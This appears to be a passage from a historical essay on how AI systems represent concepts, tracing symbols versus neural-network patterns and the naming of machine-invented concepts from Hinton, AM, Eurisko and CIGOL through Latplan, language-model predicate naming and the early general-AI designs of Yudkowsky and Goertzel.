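Hinton read these features from a diagram of the weights, with the family trees for comparison. To make the weights easier to interpret, he had reduced every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only useful ones stayed large. This sometimes led two units to share one job, because two weights of half the size have a smaller total penalty than a single full-sized one:

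(½w)² + (½w)² = ½w² < w²

Even a method meant to help people interpret the network could split a feature between units. Hinton gave a clear interpretation of only three of the six units that represented people.

He also suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active, to avoid arguing about whether the network really understands a feature such as "old". The label is a person's summary of the evidence in that list. The units in Hinton's network were easy to summarize because he had drawn the trees himself. The experiment used only 24 people, two runs and four test questions, so it shows little about how well people could read a larger network. It does show that a system can make useful units before anyone names them.

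### Generalisation and repair

A simplified calculation shows why patterns help a network generalise. Suppose one output unit indicates whether an animal can fly, and its activity is just the weighted sum of the animal's features. Let a_i be the activity of feature *i* in the pattern for a robin. When the network learns that robins fly, training changes each weight in proportion to that activity:

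change in w_i = c × a_i

where c depends on the size of the error. The output for another animal, with feature activities b_i, then changes by

c × Σ a_i b_i

The sum measures how much the two patterns overlap. If a robin and a canary each have four active features and share three, the output for the canary rises by 3c when the output for the robin rises by 4c, so the network has learned something about canaries from a fact about robins. If each bird had a single unit of its own, the overlap would be zero and learning about robins would not change the output for canaries.

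Symbolic programs can generalise too. In Collins and Quillian's network, CANARY inherits the ability to fly from BIRD, but only because a person entered the link between them. Chalmers argues that a network that uses patterns can generalise from any kind of similarity it has learned to represent, even if nobody wrote that similarity down.

The same overlap makes the network harder to repair. In Collins and Quillian's network, a person can add "can't fly" to OSTRICH without affecting any other bird. In the simplified network, if an ostrich shares two of its four features with a canary, each correction for ostriches lowers the output for canaries by half as much. More training on both birds can usually restore the right answer for canaries, but a person cannot fix the mistake by editing one entry.

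Smolensky acknowledged that when a subsymbolic system fails, people generally cannot trace the failure to one state or part of a state, which makes such systems very tricky to program by hand. Back-propagation calculates how every weight contributed to the error, so it does not need to find a single faulty state. It can correct the answer, but it does not give people a rule they can read and dispute, like the missing rule that the expert added with TEIRESIAS.

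### Does inner structure give a pattern meaning?

Chalmers also thought that patterns were better candidates than single symbols to have meanings of their own. The symbol ELEPHANT can be renamed without harm because it has no inner structure. The parts of a pattern matter, so swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" would disrupt the network, and changing the weights to compensate would interfere with other concepts. Patterns can also reflect similarities in meaning, such as "elephant" being closer to "dog" than to "teapot", whereas two atomic symbols can only be the same or different.

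This led Chalmers to a new reply to Searle, whose Chinese Room argument rests on the idea that manipulating symbols by their form cannot give them meaning. Chalmers finds this most plausible when the objects being manipulated are also the ones that are supposed to have meaning. In a subsymbolic network, the rules apply to units and connections, which nobody claims have meaning by themselves. Searle may be right that manipulating them cannot give them meaning, but that does not show that the patterns they form are meaningless. Brain cells also follow physical laws that take no account of meaning, yet people have meaningful thoughts.

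The reply weakens an objection to networks, but does not show that any pattern has a meaning. Chalmers also accepts that symbolic programs have a promising defence, that a symbol may get its meaning from how it interacts with the rest of the system. This is close to Hayes's view.

Hinton's network shows the limits of inner structure. If its 104 facts had described employees of two companies, related in the same way, the inputs and outputs would have been identical, and the network would have learned the same patterns from the same starting weights. Newman's objection therefore applies to patterns as well as to gensyms. Chalmers treats the connection to the world as a separate project, which he calls *causal grounding*.

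### Thoughts with parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the real issue was whether a complex representation has parts that are also representations, and whether the system's operations depend on how those parts fit together. They did not think the size of the unit was the issue, since classical theories had long used features smaller than concepts, for example to analyse speech sounds.

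They compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever it finds an expression of the form P&Q, it writes P. The same rule works however complicated P and Q are, because P is literally part of P&Q. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that activates another node labelled "A". The label "A&B" contains an A, but the first node does not contain the second, and the machine would run the same way without the labels.

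A reader could therefore credit the network with a structure that exists only in its labels, much as a wishful mnemonic can fool a reader. Spreading each node over many units does not solve this problem by itself, and using features may not either. The list of active features for "the dog chases the cat" might be the same as the list for "the cat chases the dog", so it would not show which animal is chasing.

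Hinton handled this by giving each role its own group of units, so the same person had different patterns in the question and in the answer. But then the network needs a way to recognise that the John in "John hit Mary" is the same as the John in "Mary divorced John". Hinton had earlier proposed a mechanism for translating between such patterns, but did not use it here. In Lisp, both sentences can use the same symbol, JOHN.

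Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument concerns *systematicity*. People who can think that the dog chases the cat can also think that the cat chases the dog. This is easy to explain if both thoughts combine the same three symbols, as CHASES(DOG, CAT) and CHASES(CAT, DOG) do. But a network might learn one and not the other. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes the resulting dilemma. Connectionism is not an adequate theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, and it is not an alternative to the classical theory if it explains systematicity by building a symbol system out of units.

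Connectionists answered with a series of networks meant to show systematic behaviour. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether these networks met the challenge. Language models have since made the first half of the dilemma much less worrying in practice. They compute on numbers rather than on one token per concept, yet they write working programs and solve long planning problems, both of which depend on how parts fit together.

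The second half could still be true, because such a network may have learned something like an internal symbol system. That would make the network easier to read, because people could look for parts with stable meanings, even though nobody wrote those parts.

### Adding a fact to a network

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a draft commentary on Smolensky's article, McCarthy (1987) asked how easily people could extend a network. He called this *elaboration tolerance*, a representation's ability to take in something new without being redesigned.

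McCarthy's first example was a network that classified rooms by their contents, such as whether they had a stove. A butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, so recognising one depends on knowing which rooms are around it, but all the network's inputs described a single room. McCarthy thought people might have to build a new network without reusing anything from the old one.

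Hinton's network did represent relations, so that complaint does not apply to it in the same form. But adding a 25th person would require a new input unit, a new output unit and more training. In a symbolic program with rules for relations such as "aunt", someone could enter the new person's parents, and the program would immediately get many other relationships right.

McCarthy's second example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud by adjusting about 20,000 weights. An English speaker who hears that Q stands for a "ch" sound and X for "sh" in Chinese names can apply this at once. McCarthy pointed out that the speaker can hardly do so by instantly adjusting thousands of connections. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), he wrote that Smolensky's answer did not deal with such special pronunciations.

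A modern language model can follow an instruction like this without any change to its weights. The sentence about Q becomes part of the input and changes the activity inside the network. McCarthy was right that the solution would not be instant retraining, but it did not require one symbol per concept either. The instruction is easy to read because it is in English, but how the network carries it out is much harder to read. The instruction also has no effect once it is no longer in the input.

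### Minsky's case for using both

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted 1991), Minsky called the choice between symbolic programs and connectionist networks "simply a wrong question". He thought symbolic programs were too rigid, because a rule either matched a situation exactly or did not apply. Networks were better at recognising patterns and weighing many small pieces of evidence, but bad at tasks such as exploring one option, going back to the starting point to explore another, and comparing the two. Such tasks require a system to store partial results without mixing them up.

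He proposed systems made of many specialised parts. Densely connected networks would do the low-level work, and fewer, more meaningful signals would pass between the higher levels. The controlling parts would use summaries of what the others did, without access to all their internal details. These summaries would also be a natural place for people to inspect the system, although a part can use an incorrect summary.

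Minsky considered the "Problem of Opacity" the most serious weakness of networks. Neither people nor other parts of the system can get at the knowledge held in a network's weights. The more widely a network spreads its knowledge, the harder it is to pick out the important parts. Minsky thought this would eventually limit learning too, because a system cannot easily revise or build on an idea it has never represented as a separate piece. He therefore expected uniform networks to fail beyond a certain size, though he accepted that this size might be large enough for practical purposes.

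That prediction now looks weak. Networks have grown much larger and kept improving, although modern ones have more built-in structure than the uniform networks Minsky criticised. His complaint about opacity has held up better, and researchers are still trying to attach reliable labels to features in today's networks.

Minsky also pointed out that symbols can be opaque when they are too fine. With four statements A, B, C and D, a program might store this formula, where AB means that A and B are both true:

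AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD

Every symbol is clear, and the formula means that at least two of the four statements are true, but no single unit in it stands for "at least two". The same kind of formula for "at least 10 of these 20 statements are true" has 184,756 terms. Nobody could understand it by reading the terms one at a time. To make it readable, a person or a program would have to notice the pattern and introduce a new symbol for it.

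## How can a system make its own symbols, and who names them?

A new symbol needs a definition, which determines how the program uses it, and a label for people to read. When a program makes its own symbols, the definition and the label often come from different sources. In Hinton's family-tree network, training produced the units and Hinton interpreted them. Steels's robots, however, invented both their categories and their words. Symbolic programs have created new concepts since the mid-1970s, and their records often show how a concept arose and who named it.

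### How AM arrived at numbers

Before starting Cyc, Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics, and described it in his thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976). The program began with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, lists and operations on them, which did not include numbers. It also had about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, for exploring concepts and judging how interesting they were. Each concept was a frame with slots for its definition, examples, worth and so on, and most of the slots were empty at first. AM kept a ranked list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and repeatedly carried out the one with the best supporting reasons. During a task, a heuristic could fill a slot, propose another task or create a new concept.

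AM reached numbers in a few steps:

1. It searched for pairs of equal structures and found very few. One of its heuristics recommends trying a more general version of a concept when examples are rare.
2. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Without the condition about first elements, the definition is true of any two lists of the same length. AM created this more general concept, Same-size.
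3. AM then looked for a standard form that would be equal for any two structures of the same size. It found one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that a list of three colours and a list of three cities both become (T T T).
4. AM made a new concept for these collections of T's. The user, meaning the person watching the program run, renamed it "Numbers".

The label fits well, because operations on the collections behave like arithmetic. Joining (T T) and (T T T) gives (T T T T T), and AM soon had versions of addition, subtraction and multiplication. The user named other concepts in the same way:

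| What AM had created | What the user called it |
|---|---|
| Collections containing only T's | Numbers |
| Self-Add, which adds a number to itself | Doubling |
| Self-Times, which multiplies a number by itself | Squaring |
| Numbers with exactly two divisors | Primes |

AM's own labels often described how it had built a concept, so they were accurate but grew longer and harder to read with each step. The operation G-Union∘MR2-BBP2, for example, turned out to be multiplication, which AM already had. Renaming a concept should have changed only what people read, but because of a bug, AM had a 5% chance of entering an infinite loop if the user renamed the concept it was working on.

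### Who discovered the primes?

In one run, a heuristic about extreme cases led AM to search for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors, such as 13, and 11 with three, all squares. AM then found that the square root of a number with three divisors always seemed to have two, as with 169 and 13. It estimated the chance of a coincidence at below one in a thousand and raised its interest score for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers "Primes".

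AM had therefore picked out the primes and rated them highly before anyone named its concept. The label still conveyed far more to readers than AM had found, because it reminded them of everything they knew about primes. AM later conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which suggests that the name fit its concept. It could not prove the conjecture, because Lenat had given it no concept of proof.

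AM's printed comments made it look more thoughtful than it was. When it reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, it predicted that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". This came from a simple rule. AM had defined primes through divisors, so it marked conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division as promising, and Goldbach's conjecture is about addition. Lenat warned that most of AM's phrases were mere tokens. Even its reasons for choosing a task were English sentences that it could compare with each other but not analyse.

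Lenat also tried making AM alternate between its best task and a random one. AM took only about twice as long to make progress, but the user no longer found it credible as a rational researcher. So the user's impression of AM depended heavily on the order of its tasks, and not only on what it found.

It is also hard to tell how much people helped. Lenat writes that AM received no help in its best run, but the record of that run shows the user supplying procedures for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors.

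By Lenat's count, about 130 of the 200 or so concepts that AM created were acceptable, and about two dozen of those were significant. Nearly all the significant ones were already well known to mathematicians. Another 60 or 70 concepts were poor, including the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2.

AM also made mistakes that a person could find by reading its definitions. It had one concept for multiplying square numbers and another for multiplications whose result is a square. It found only a few examples of the second, and all of them happened to use square numbers, so it merged the two concepts. The merge was wrong because two numbers that aren't squares can also have a square product, as in 2 × 8 = 16.

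### Why did AM work?

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate how AI researchers often built impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. They thought AM performed impressively but found its techniques "somewhat obscure". They warned at the start that a researcher's written theory may not match the program in detail, even though the program is supposed to be the evidence for the theory.

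Lenat (1982) wrote notes replying to a critique that seems to be an early draft of this article. He accepted that AM had about 150 rules rather than 243 if they were counted as they stood in the code, where some were very large. He also accepted that the obscure parts, where AM wrote short Lisp programs and tested them on examples, were "at the heart of why and how AM worked".

Anyone could read AM's heuristics in English, but AM made new concepts largely through code that the English did not explain. The advice to generalise a concept that has few examples, for instance, does not specify which condition to drop.

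Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains why changing code worked so well in AM. AM's definitions were short pieces of Lisp, and Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to one useful definition often produced another. For example, a small change turned the definition of equal lists into a definition of lists of the same length.

Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, argue that the choice of representation is crucial, and ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. AM made the new symbols, but on their account some of the credit belongs to Lisp, a notation designed by people, because it made many good ones easy to find.

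The explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require running AM with a different notation. Lenat's experiments mostly changed AM's starting concepts and priorities. For example, AM no longer discovered numbers when he removed the concept of Equality. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

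### Eurisko and the category its designer left out

AM eventually ran out of useful things to do because it could not invent heuristics for the new areas it reached. Lenat designed a successor, Eurisko, to invent them. The changes that had worked on AM's mathematical definitions almost always ruined a heuristic, so Lenat divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing a slot usually produced something meaningful. Eurisko could make better symbols, but only after people had given it this more suitable vocabulary.

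Lenat reports results in eight areas, the best known being a war game called Traveller. Eurisko designed a fleet that won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. People had entered 146 concepts for Traveller by hand. Most had readable labels, such as EnergyGun, but three were called H61, H62 and H63. Eurisko could also record who had created a concept and when, so a reader could see whom to ask about it.

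Simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, and the guns' worth score fell from 500 to 100. This led to a new heuristic, that a weapon which can't hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, but range was not the main problem with energy guns. The new heuristic combined a useful rule with a wrong reason, like the medical students' story about bacteria eating glucose.

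Eurisko also created a category for *metarules*, which are rules that can operate on other rules. Lenat had deliberately left this category out because he saw no need to separate metarules from the rest. Eurisko kept it after finding that metarules took much longer to run on rules than on other concepts. The category was easy to name because AI researchers already had a word for it, but a concept that people had never needed before would have been much harder to name.

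Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM had seemed to promise a generation of automated "super-mathematicians", but none had appeared.

### A predicate called q17

AM's user could choose whether to rename a concept, but the learning program CIGOL made naming part of its procedure. *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) describes how CIGOL adds to an incomplete set of logical rules. These rules use *predicates*, which are properties or relations such as animal(X). CIGOL can also create new predicates, a process researchers call *predicate invention*.

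Suppose a program has these two rules:

needs_care(X) if animal(X) and young(X)

needs_care(X) if animal(X) and ill(X)

They have the same conclusion and share one condition. The program can keep what they share and replace the part that differs with a new predicate:

needs_care(X) if animal(X) and q17(X)

q17(X) if young(X)

q17(X) if ill(X)

*Resolution*, a standard step in logical reasoning, can replace a condition in one rule with the conditions from another rule that would establish it. Replacing q17(X) in the first new rule using the second gives the old rule about young animals, and using the third instead gives the old rule about ill ones. CIGOL runs resolution in reverse, starting with the old rules and looking for new ones that could have produced them.

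The new rules are slightly longer, with seven uses of predicates instead of six. But q17 saves space if the program can use it again. For example, if young passengers and ill passengers travel free, the program needs two more rules without q17 but only one more with it, which brings the totals to twelve and ten uses. CIGOL favors simple concepts, and by this rough measure, inventing q17 would be justified only once the program could use it twice.

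CIGOL then prompts its human teacher to name the new predicate. Someone might reasonably choose "vulnerable", but that word means more than the program's rules support. The program can derive that q17 is true of anything young or ill, but it has no rules about old or injured animals, and nothing connects q17 with danger. The name "young_or_ill" would be exact, though clumsier.

If the user replaces q17 with "vulnerable" everywhere, and no other symbol has that name, the program reaches the same conclusions as before. The label can still cause changes later. Another person might add the rule

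vulnerable(X) if old(X)

because it is obviously true of the English word. The program would then conclude that every old animal needs care. That might be an improvement, but the reason for it came from the label, not from the data.

A worse problem arises if the knowledge base already uses "vulnerable" for a species at risk of extinction. The two symbols would then merge, and the program would conclude that a healthy adult animal needs care because its species is at risk.

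Names also make it easier for people to teach the program. CIGOL tests its generalisations through questions to the teacher. A teacher would have to look up the rules to say whether everything old is q17, but most people could answer the same question about "vulnerable" straight away. However, they might answer based on the word's usual English meaning rather than the program's rules. Muggleton and Buntine's several example sessions, in which CIGOL introduces and generalises new predicates, show that the method can work, but not how often people's names fit the predicates it invents.

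### Drescher's symbols for things out of sight

We can replace q17 with "young or ill" without losing anything. Gary Drescher wanted a program to create symbols that have no such definition. *Made-up minds* (Drescher, 1989), a thesis that became a book in 1991, describes a program based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of how infants learn. The program controls a simulated hand and eye. It starts with simple actions and sensations and uses them to build *schemas*, each of which predicts that an action will have a certain result in a certain context.

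For example, one schema might predict that moving the hand left will lead to a touch. It is usually wrong, because usually nothing is there. But once it has been right, it tends to be right again for a while, even if the hand moves away in between. The program can't currently sense anything that explains the difference, so it creates a *synthetic item*, a new symbol for whatever unseen condition makes the schema work. It switches the item on when the schema succeeds and off when it fails. It can also learn how long the condition usually lasts and what else indicates it. Other schemas can then use the item in their own contexts and results.

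A person would probably label this item "object on the left". The program reproduced several early steps in what Piaget described as the infant's discovery that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them. But the label again implies more than the item represents. People expect an object to have a shape and to remain the same object when it moves, whereas this item stands only for whatever makes one movement end in a touch, which could be a wall.

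"Object on the left" is easier to check than "vulnerable", because somebody can add an object to the simulated world, remove it and see what happens to the item. The item is also tied to touch and movement without anyone interpreting it, although Drescher chose the actions and sensations. The main limitation is that the world was simulated and very simple.

### Symbols learned from pictures

Drescher's program started with sensations that already had a meaning for its designer, such as a touch. Latplan starts with only pixels. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2017) introduced the program, which learns to solve puzzles from pictures without being told what is in them. In a later version, its training data are pairs of pictures that show a puzzle before and after one move. Latplan works as follows:

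1. A neural network turns each picture into a list of ones and zeros, and another network tries to rebuild the picture from the list. Training makes the rebuilt pictures resemble the originals. Each position in the list then serves as a symbol that is either true or false.
2. Latplan learns symbols for actions, along with when each action is possible and which of the true-or-false symbols it changes.
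3. Given a picture of the starting position and one of the goal, a conventional planner uses these symbols to find a plan.
4. The second network turns each state in the plan back into a picture.

The 2017 version solved picture-based versions of three puzzles: Towers of Hanoi, Lights Out and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small grid.

Latplan's symbols need to be stable, even though they don't need names. A planner can only test whether a symbol is true or false, so if a symbol is sometimes true and sometimes false for the same position, the planner treats that position as two different ones. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), a fuller account of Latplan, reports that the symbols became more stable when training favoured each one being true only about 10% of the time.

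People can't read a plan written in these symbols. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) explains that a person or robot has to follow the pictures instead. A plan that works in the learned symbols may be impossible in the real puzzle, and a person can see this in the pictures if, for example, a tile jumps across the board. But the pictures don't show which symbol or action caused the mistake. Someone could change one symbol from true to false and look at the new picture, but the effect might depend on all the other symbols. A person can therefore understand a whole Latplan state from its picture, but not the individual symbols.

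Latplan also assumes that each picture shows everything that matters. It could not learn that a covered box contains a ball unless something in the picture revealed it. Drescher's program created synthetic items to represent unseen conditions of this kind.

### When a language model supplies the name

Language models can now suggest names for unnamed predicates, a job that CIGOL gave to its teacher. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such procedure, and the suggested names were promising on a few sets of rules that the researchers had written by hand. The names may still imply too much, because seeing "animal", "young" and "ill" around q17 could lead a model to suggest "vulnerable", just as it could lead a person to. *ADVENT* (2026) uses a language model to invent the predicates themselves.

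Several recent robot planners start with a symbol's name. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, proposes many predicates that might be useful for a task. It also uses camera images to classify each one as true or false. A learning procedure then keeps a small set that works well for planning. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) combines a language model's proposals with predicates learned from a robot's data.

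*ExoPredicator* (2025) asks a model for a small set of essential predicates, each with a name and a statement of what it asserts. Its instructions rule out combinations of other predicates, such as "young or ill", though a model could still propose the same combination under a single name, such as "vulnerable". ExoPredicator then scores sets of predicates and chooses the one that helps a planner use less computation to find plans similar to successful demonstrations. The score measures whether the predicates are useful, not whether their names are accurate.

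In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a model receives an observation of a kitchen and a list of predicates, and reports which ones are true. A second prompt corrects misspelt object names and removes predicates that are not on the list. This step catches badly written answers, but not a false report that a cupboard is open.

A symbol's name has a new role in such systems, because a vision-language model uses the name IsFastened to decide whether a cap is fastened. If an engineer changed the name to G12 and gave no description, the model would lack the information it needs to check the cap. The name supplies much of the definition, so the meaning people take from it is closer to the meaning the system uses than it was in the older programs.

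A predicate's name can still differ from what the predicate detects. Suppose a model applies the predicate IsFastened whenever a cap is on an engine. If every cap in the demonstrations is either off or screwed tight, the predicate will look perfect and the planner will do well. To find the error, somebody would have to show the model a cap resting on the engine but not screwed in.

*PDDL-ART* (2026) examines meaning more directly. It tests whether vision-language models, including GPT-5.5, can write planning descriptions that are semantically correct as well as valid in form. It also tests whether they can tell when a predicate isn't visible in an image and use another tool to evaluate it. The tests cover two household tasks and four engine maintenance tasks, with up to 12 objects and 37 actions.

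One of the tasks, an oil change, shows how a set of predicates can be inadequate even when every name is accurate. The cap is fastened at the start and has to be fastened at the end. If the goal is only IsFastened(cap), it is already met, and a planner can leave the cap alone. The description may therefore need another predicate, IsOpenedOnce(cap). That name is clear, but the robot cannot tell from a photograph of the closed cap whether the predicate is true, so it needs some record of what it has already done.

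## What did early designs for general AI leave to the system?

CIGOL, Drescher's program and Latplan each made symbols for a narrow purpose, inside a structure that people had designed. Between about 1998 and 2008, a few researchers tried to design such a structure for *artificial general intelligence*, a single system that could learn to solve nearly any problem a person can. They had to decide which parts a programmer should write and which the system should learn. Only some of their designs became working programs, and none produced general intelligence, so they are better evidence of how people thought about this choice than of which answer is right.

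### Yudkowsky's first design

Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished plan for an AI that would improve its own program, with a section titled "Grounding (vs. symbols and stochastics)". A week later, in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998), he called both approaches "flat wrong". He expected that people would have to program thought by hand, with a lot of hard work, and that it would not appear by itself from manipulating symbols or training a neural network.

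In 1999, Yudkowsky answered a reader who objected that his design looked like classical AI. He said its modules would contain small pieces of code for things like causality and similarity, not knowledge about cars or the French Revolution. This differed from Cyc, whose staff typed in facts. He modelled the design partly on Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves analogies between strings of letters. Copycat builds an analogy out of smaller perceptions, such as detecting that two neighbouring letters are the same.

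A symbol in this design had to work across modules, so that the symbol for a cat brought up both fur and a meow. Yudkowsky called this "the research problem of symbolics" and admitted in March 1999 that he did not know how such symbols worked, or what programs them in people. His candidates for what would program them in the AI included heuristics, help from programmers and the AI's own deliberate design. These differ on who should make the symbols, so the design left that question open.

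By June 2000, Yudkowsky had divided the work more clearly. Programmers would code a sensory modality, then train the concepts, then teach the thoughts. A *sensory modality* is a sense, such as vision, together with the processing behind it.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, described a sensory module for computer code, which he considered an AI's natural surroundings. The module would see code but not write it. A human programmer has to read and reason to notice that a program follows a stored memory address without first checking that it leads anywhere, but the module would register this directly, as an eye registers an edge. One way to build this perception would be to simulate each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. Yudkowsky warned against writing the higher layers directly as code, because he thought layers written that way would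 never become flexible.

### Had he avoided the Lisp token?

In April 2001, Yudkowsky summarised the design as a chain in which code provides the sensory modalities, the modalities provide material for concepts, concepts combine into thoughts, and thoughts make up intelligence. He wrote that classical AI had never had any concepts, only Lisp tokens in their place. On his account, a person who understands "green hotdog" ends up with a picture of one in the visual system, which a token cannot supply.

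Jim Fehlinger, a self-described amateur, replied that the chain was too static and "dangerously perched on the edge" of the "suggestively-named Lisp token" fallacy, which Yudkowsky had already dismissed in others. That fallacy is much the same as McDermott's wishful mnemonic. Fehlinger preferred the account of the brain in John McCrone's book *Going Inside*, in which each cell's activity takes time to settle and comes to reflect what the rest of the brain is doing.

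Yudkowsky answered that the design had four layers of behaviour above the code, none of which merely copied the layer below. This addresses the complaint that the design was static, but not the one about Lisp tokens. "Concept" and "thought" were also suggestive names for parts that nobody had built, and having several such parts does not make any of them work. A better defence would be to rename the concept layer L3 and explain what L3 has to do.

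### Concepts built on senses

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, came closer to that defence. The paper describes five levels:

1. Code, which programmers write.
2. Sensory modalities, which programmers also design. Yudkowsky suggested starting with senses for complex virtual environments instead of copying human sight.
3. Concepts, which the system learns from experience and stores.
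4. Thoughts, which the system builds from concepts as it needs them.
5. Deliberation, in which the system uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict and plan.

The paper sets three main requirements for a concept. The system must be able to use it both to recognise and to imagine examples, it must have enough internal detail to combine with other concepts, and the system must be able to form it from experience with a realistic amount of computing. These requirements would still mean something if the concept level were called L3, but they don't specify a mechanism for meeting them.

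Yudkowsky illustrates the second requirement by asking readers to imagine a triangular light bulb. He pictured a glass pyramid with smooth edges. To form this image, his mind had to pick out the triangle's shape and ignore its colour, turn a flat shape into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. A Lisp program can store TRIANGULAR next to LIGHTBULB, but neither token contains anything about edges. He offered this as an illustration, not as evidence, because people cannot observe most of the mental process.

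His argument against relying on tokens uses addition. Imagine programmers who do not know how a computer adds, and who enter every sum as a separate fact. For two numbers of 32 binary digits each, they would need

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 18 billion billion entries

An adding circuit needs no table of sums, because it works on the digits inside each number. Yudkowsky suspected that many of AI's troubles with common sense had a similar cause. For example, a system that can picture a journey does not need to store the fact that someone who goes from A to B and then to C has gone from A to C.

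The journey is a weak example because a single rule in logic covers every A, B and C. Knowing in advance which rules a program will need is harder, and a system that can simulate a scene has an advantage in such cases. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison with addition was partly unfair. A stranger could work out that a table of sums was about arithmetic even with all the names scrambled, but he thought nobody could work out the subject of a semantic network that way.

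### Opaque to the system

Yudkowsky also used the word "opacity", but he meant that an AI may be unable to modify content that came from outside it. In this sense, an entry that people can read easily can still be opaque to the system. For instance, a programmer might write a routine that recognises butterflies and comment every line, and the AI might still have no way to extend it to moths.

Yudkowsky called a related danger *isolation*. If programmers hand the AI a finished concept, the concept may lack the connections the AI would have made while learning it. Programmers might have to supply some concepts to get the AI started, but he wanted them to build those concepts with versions of the AI's own concept-forming tools, and he wanted the AI to replace those concepts as soon as possible.

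Eurisko suggests that hand-written content need not be opaque in Yudkowsky's sense, since the labelled slots in its heuristics made them easier for the program to change and for people to read. In Yudkowsky's design, the parts that the AI could modify most easily might be much harder for people to read. A learned concept would be a pattern interacting with many feature detectors, with no list of properties to look up. Someone could perhaps ask the system to imagine an example and look at the result, but as with Latplan's pictures, this would not show which part of the pattern was wrong.

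The design never became a working AI. *Coding a Transhuman AI* was at version 2.0a in May 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000) announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". But in February 2002, he was still writing design notes and had not assembled a programming team.

### How Webmind came to need more wiring

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who helped found the company Webmind in 1997, wanted to leave more of the structure to the system. In *WebMind*, an early description of the company's program, he writes that the program develops its own structures instead of relying too heavily on programmers' intuitions. The program was a network of nodes and links. A node could hold a text, a database file or a category, but most of the information in it recorded its relations to other parts of the network. Small pieces of software moved among the nodes, looking for new relations to record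 as links.

Over time, developers specified more of the program by hand. Goertzel, Wang and colleagues recount in *Digital Intuition* that a small network of simple agents, which Goertzel built in 1994, showed no interesting behaviour. In 1998 the company's team divided the program into modules for reasoning, language, numerical data and other abilities, each with its own types of node. They compared this to the specialised wiring people are born with.

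The team had also hoped that the program would learn language without supervision, but this did not work well enough. Instead, they had it learn rules from collections of text whose grammar people had already analysed. They considered this only a partial solution, because the program still needed a way to adapt the rules through its own experience. So they created Baby Webmind, which shared a simple simulated world with its teachers. There it could handle files, folders and financial data and connect words to them. This is close to what Harnad wanted, except that the things the words stood for were themselves data.

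At the start of 2001, all the modules worked together for the first time. The network had millions of nodes and billions of links. It was slow and used too much memory, and its hundreds of parameters affected one another in complex ways, which made it very difficult to tune. Goertzel predicted that the program would hold highly intelligent conversations in English within one to three years. By April 2001 the company was filing for bankruptcy.

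A programmer could read an individual link, but not billions of them. Webmind could also export rules about how words and concepts were related, which Goertzel and colleagues compare to a very intelligent thesaurus. Simpler programs could then use these rules to search or sort documents. The rules were easier for people to inspect because there was less to read, but they did not include a record of how the full network had arrived at them.

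The program's most impressive results came from finance. Goertzel reported that adding information from news text raised accuracy in predicting the direction of the Dow Jones index from 63.5% to 90.0%. These are a company's figures for its own product. Even if accurate, they are weak evidence for the value of a self-organising mind, because the team later found that it could make such predictions with a much simpler system.

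### Does a concept need a name?

Goertzel went on to design a successor called Novamente. In May 2002, he and Yudkowsky compared their designs on a mailing list. Goertzel described a concept he had just invented, the functions on the interval from −5 to 5 whose third derivative stays between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky replied that this was not much of a concept until it had a name, and suggested "dodomorphic fizzbin". Goertzel disagreed, saying that he often had concepts without names and named them only to write them down or tell other people about them.

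Much of this disagreement came from how the two systems would store things. Novamente could treat any structure of nodes and links as a single node, so a new combination could immediately become part of a larger one. In Yudkowsky's design, Goertzel's description was a thought, and it would become a full concept only when the system had stored it in a form that later thoughts could call up by name.

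But "dodomorphic fizzbin" means nothing to a reader, so a gensym would have worked just as well. Both designs need a way to refer to a new concept, but it doesn't have to be a word that people understand.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a concept contains. Goertzel thought that creative thinking depends on opening concepts up and recombining their contents. Yudkowsky replied that Novamente represented everything as propositions, so its concepts had no contents to recombine. He believed that even abstract thinking uses a kind of imagery. Goertzel thought that some abstract thinking does not, and pointed out that visual thinking helps much less in abstract algebra than in calculus.

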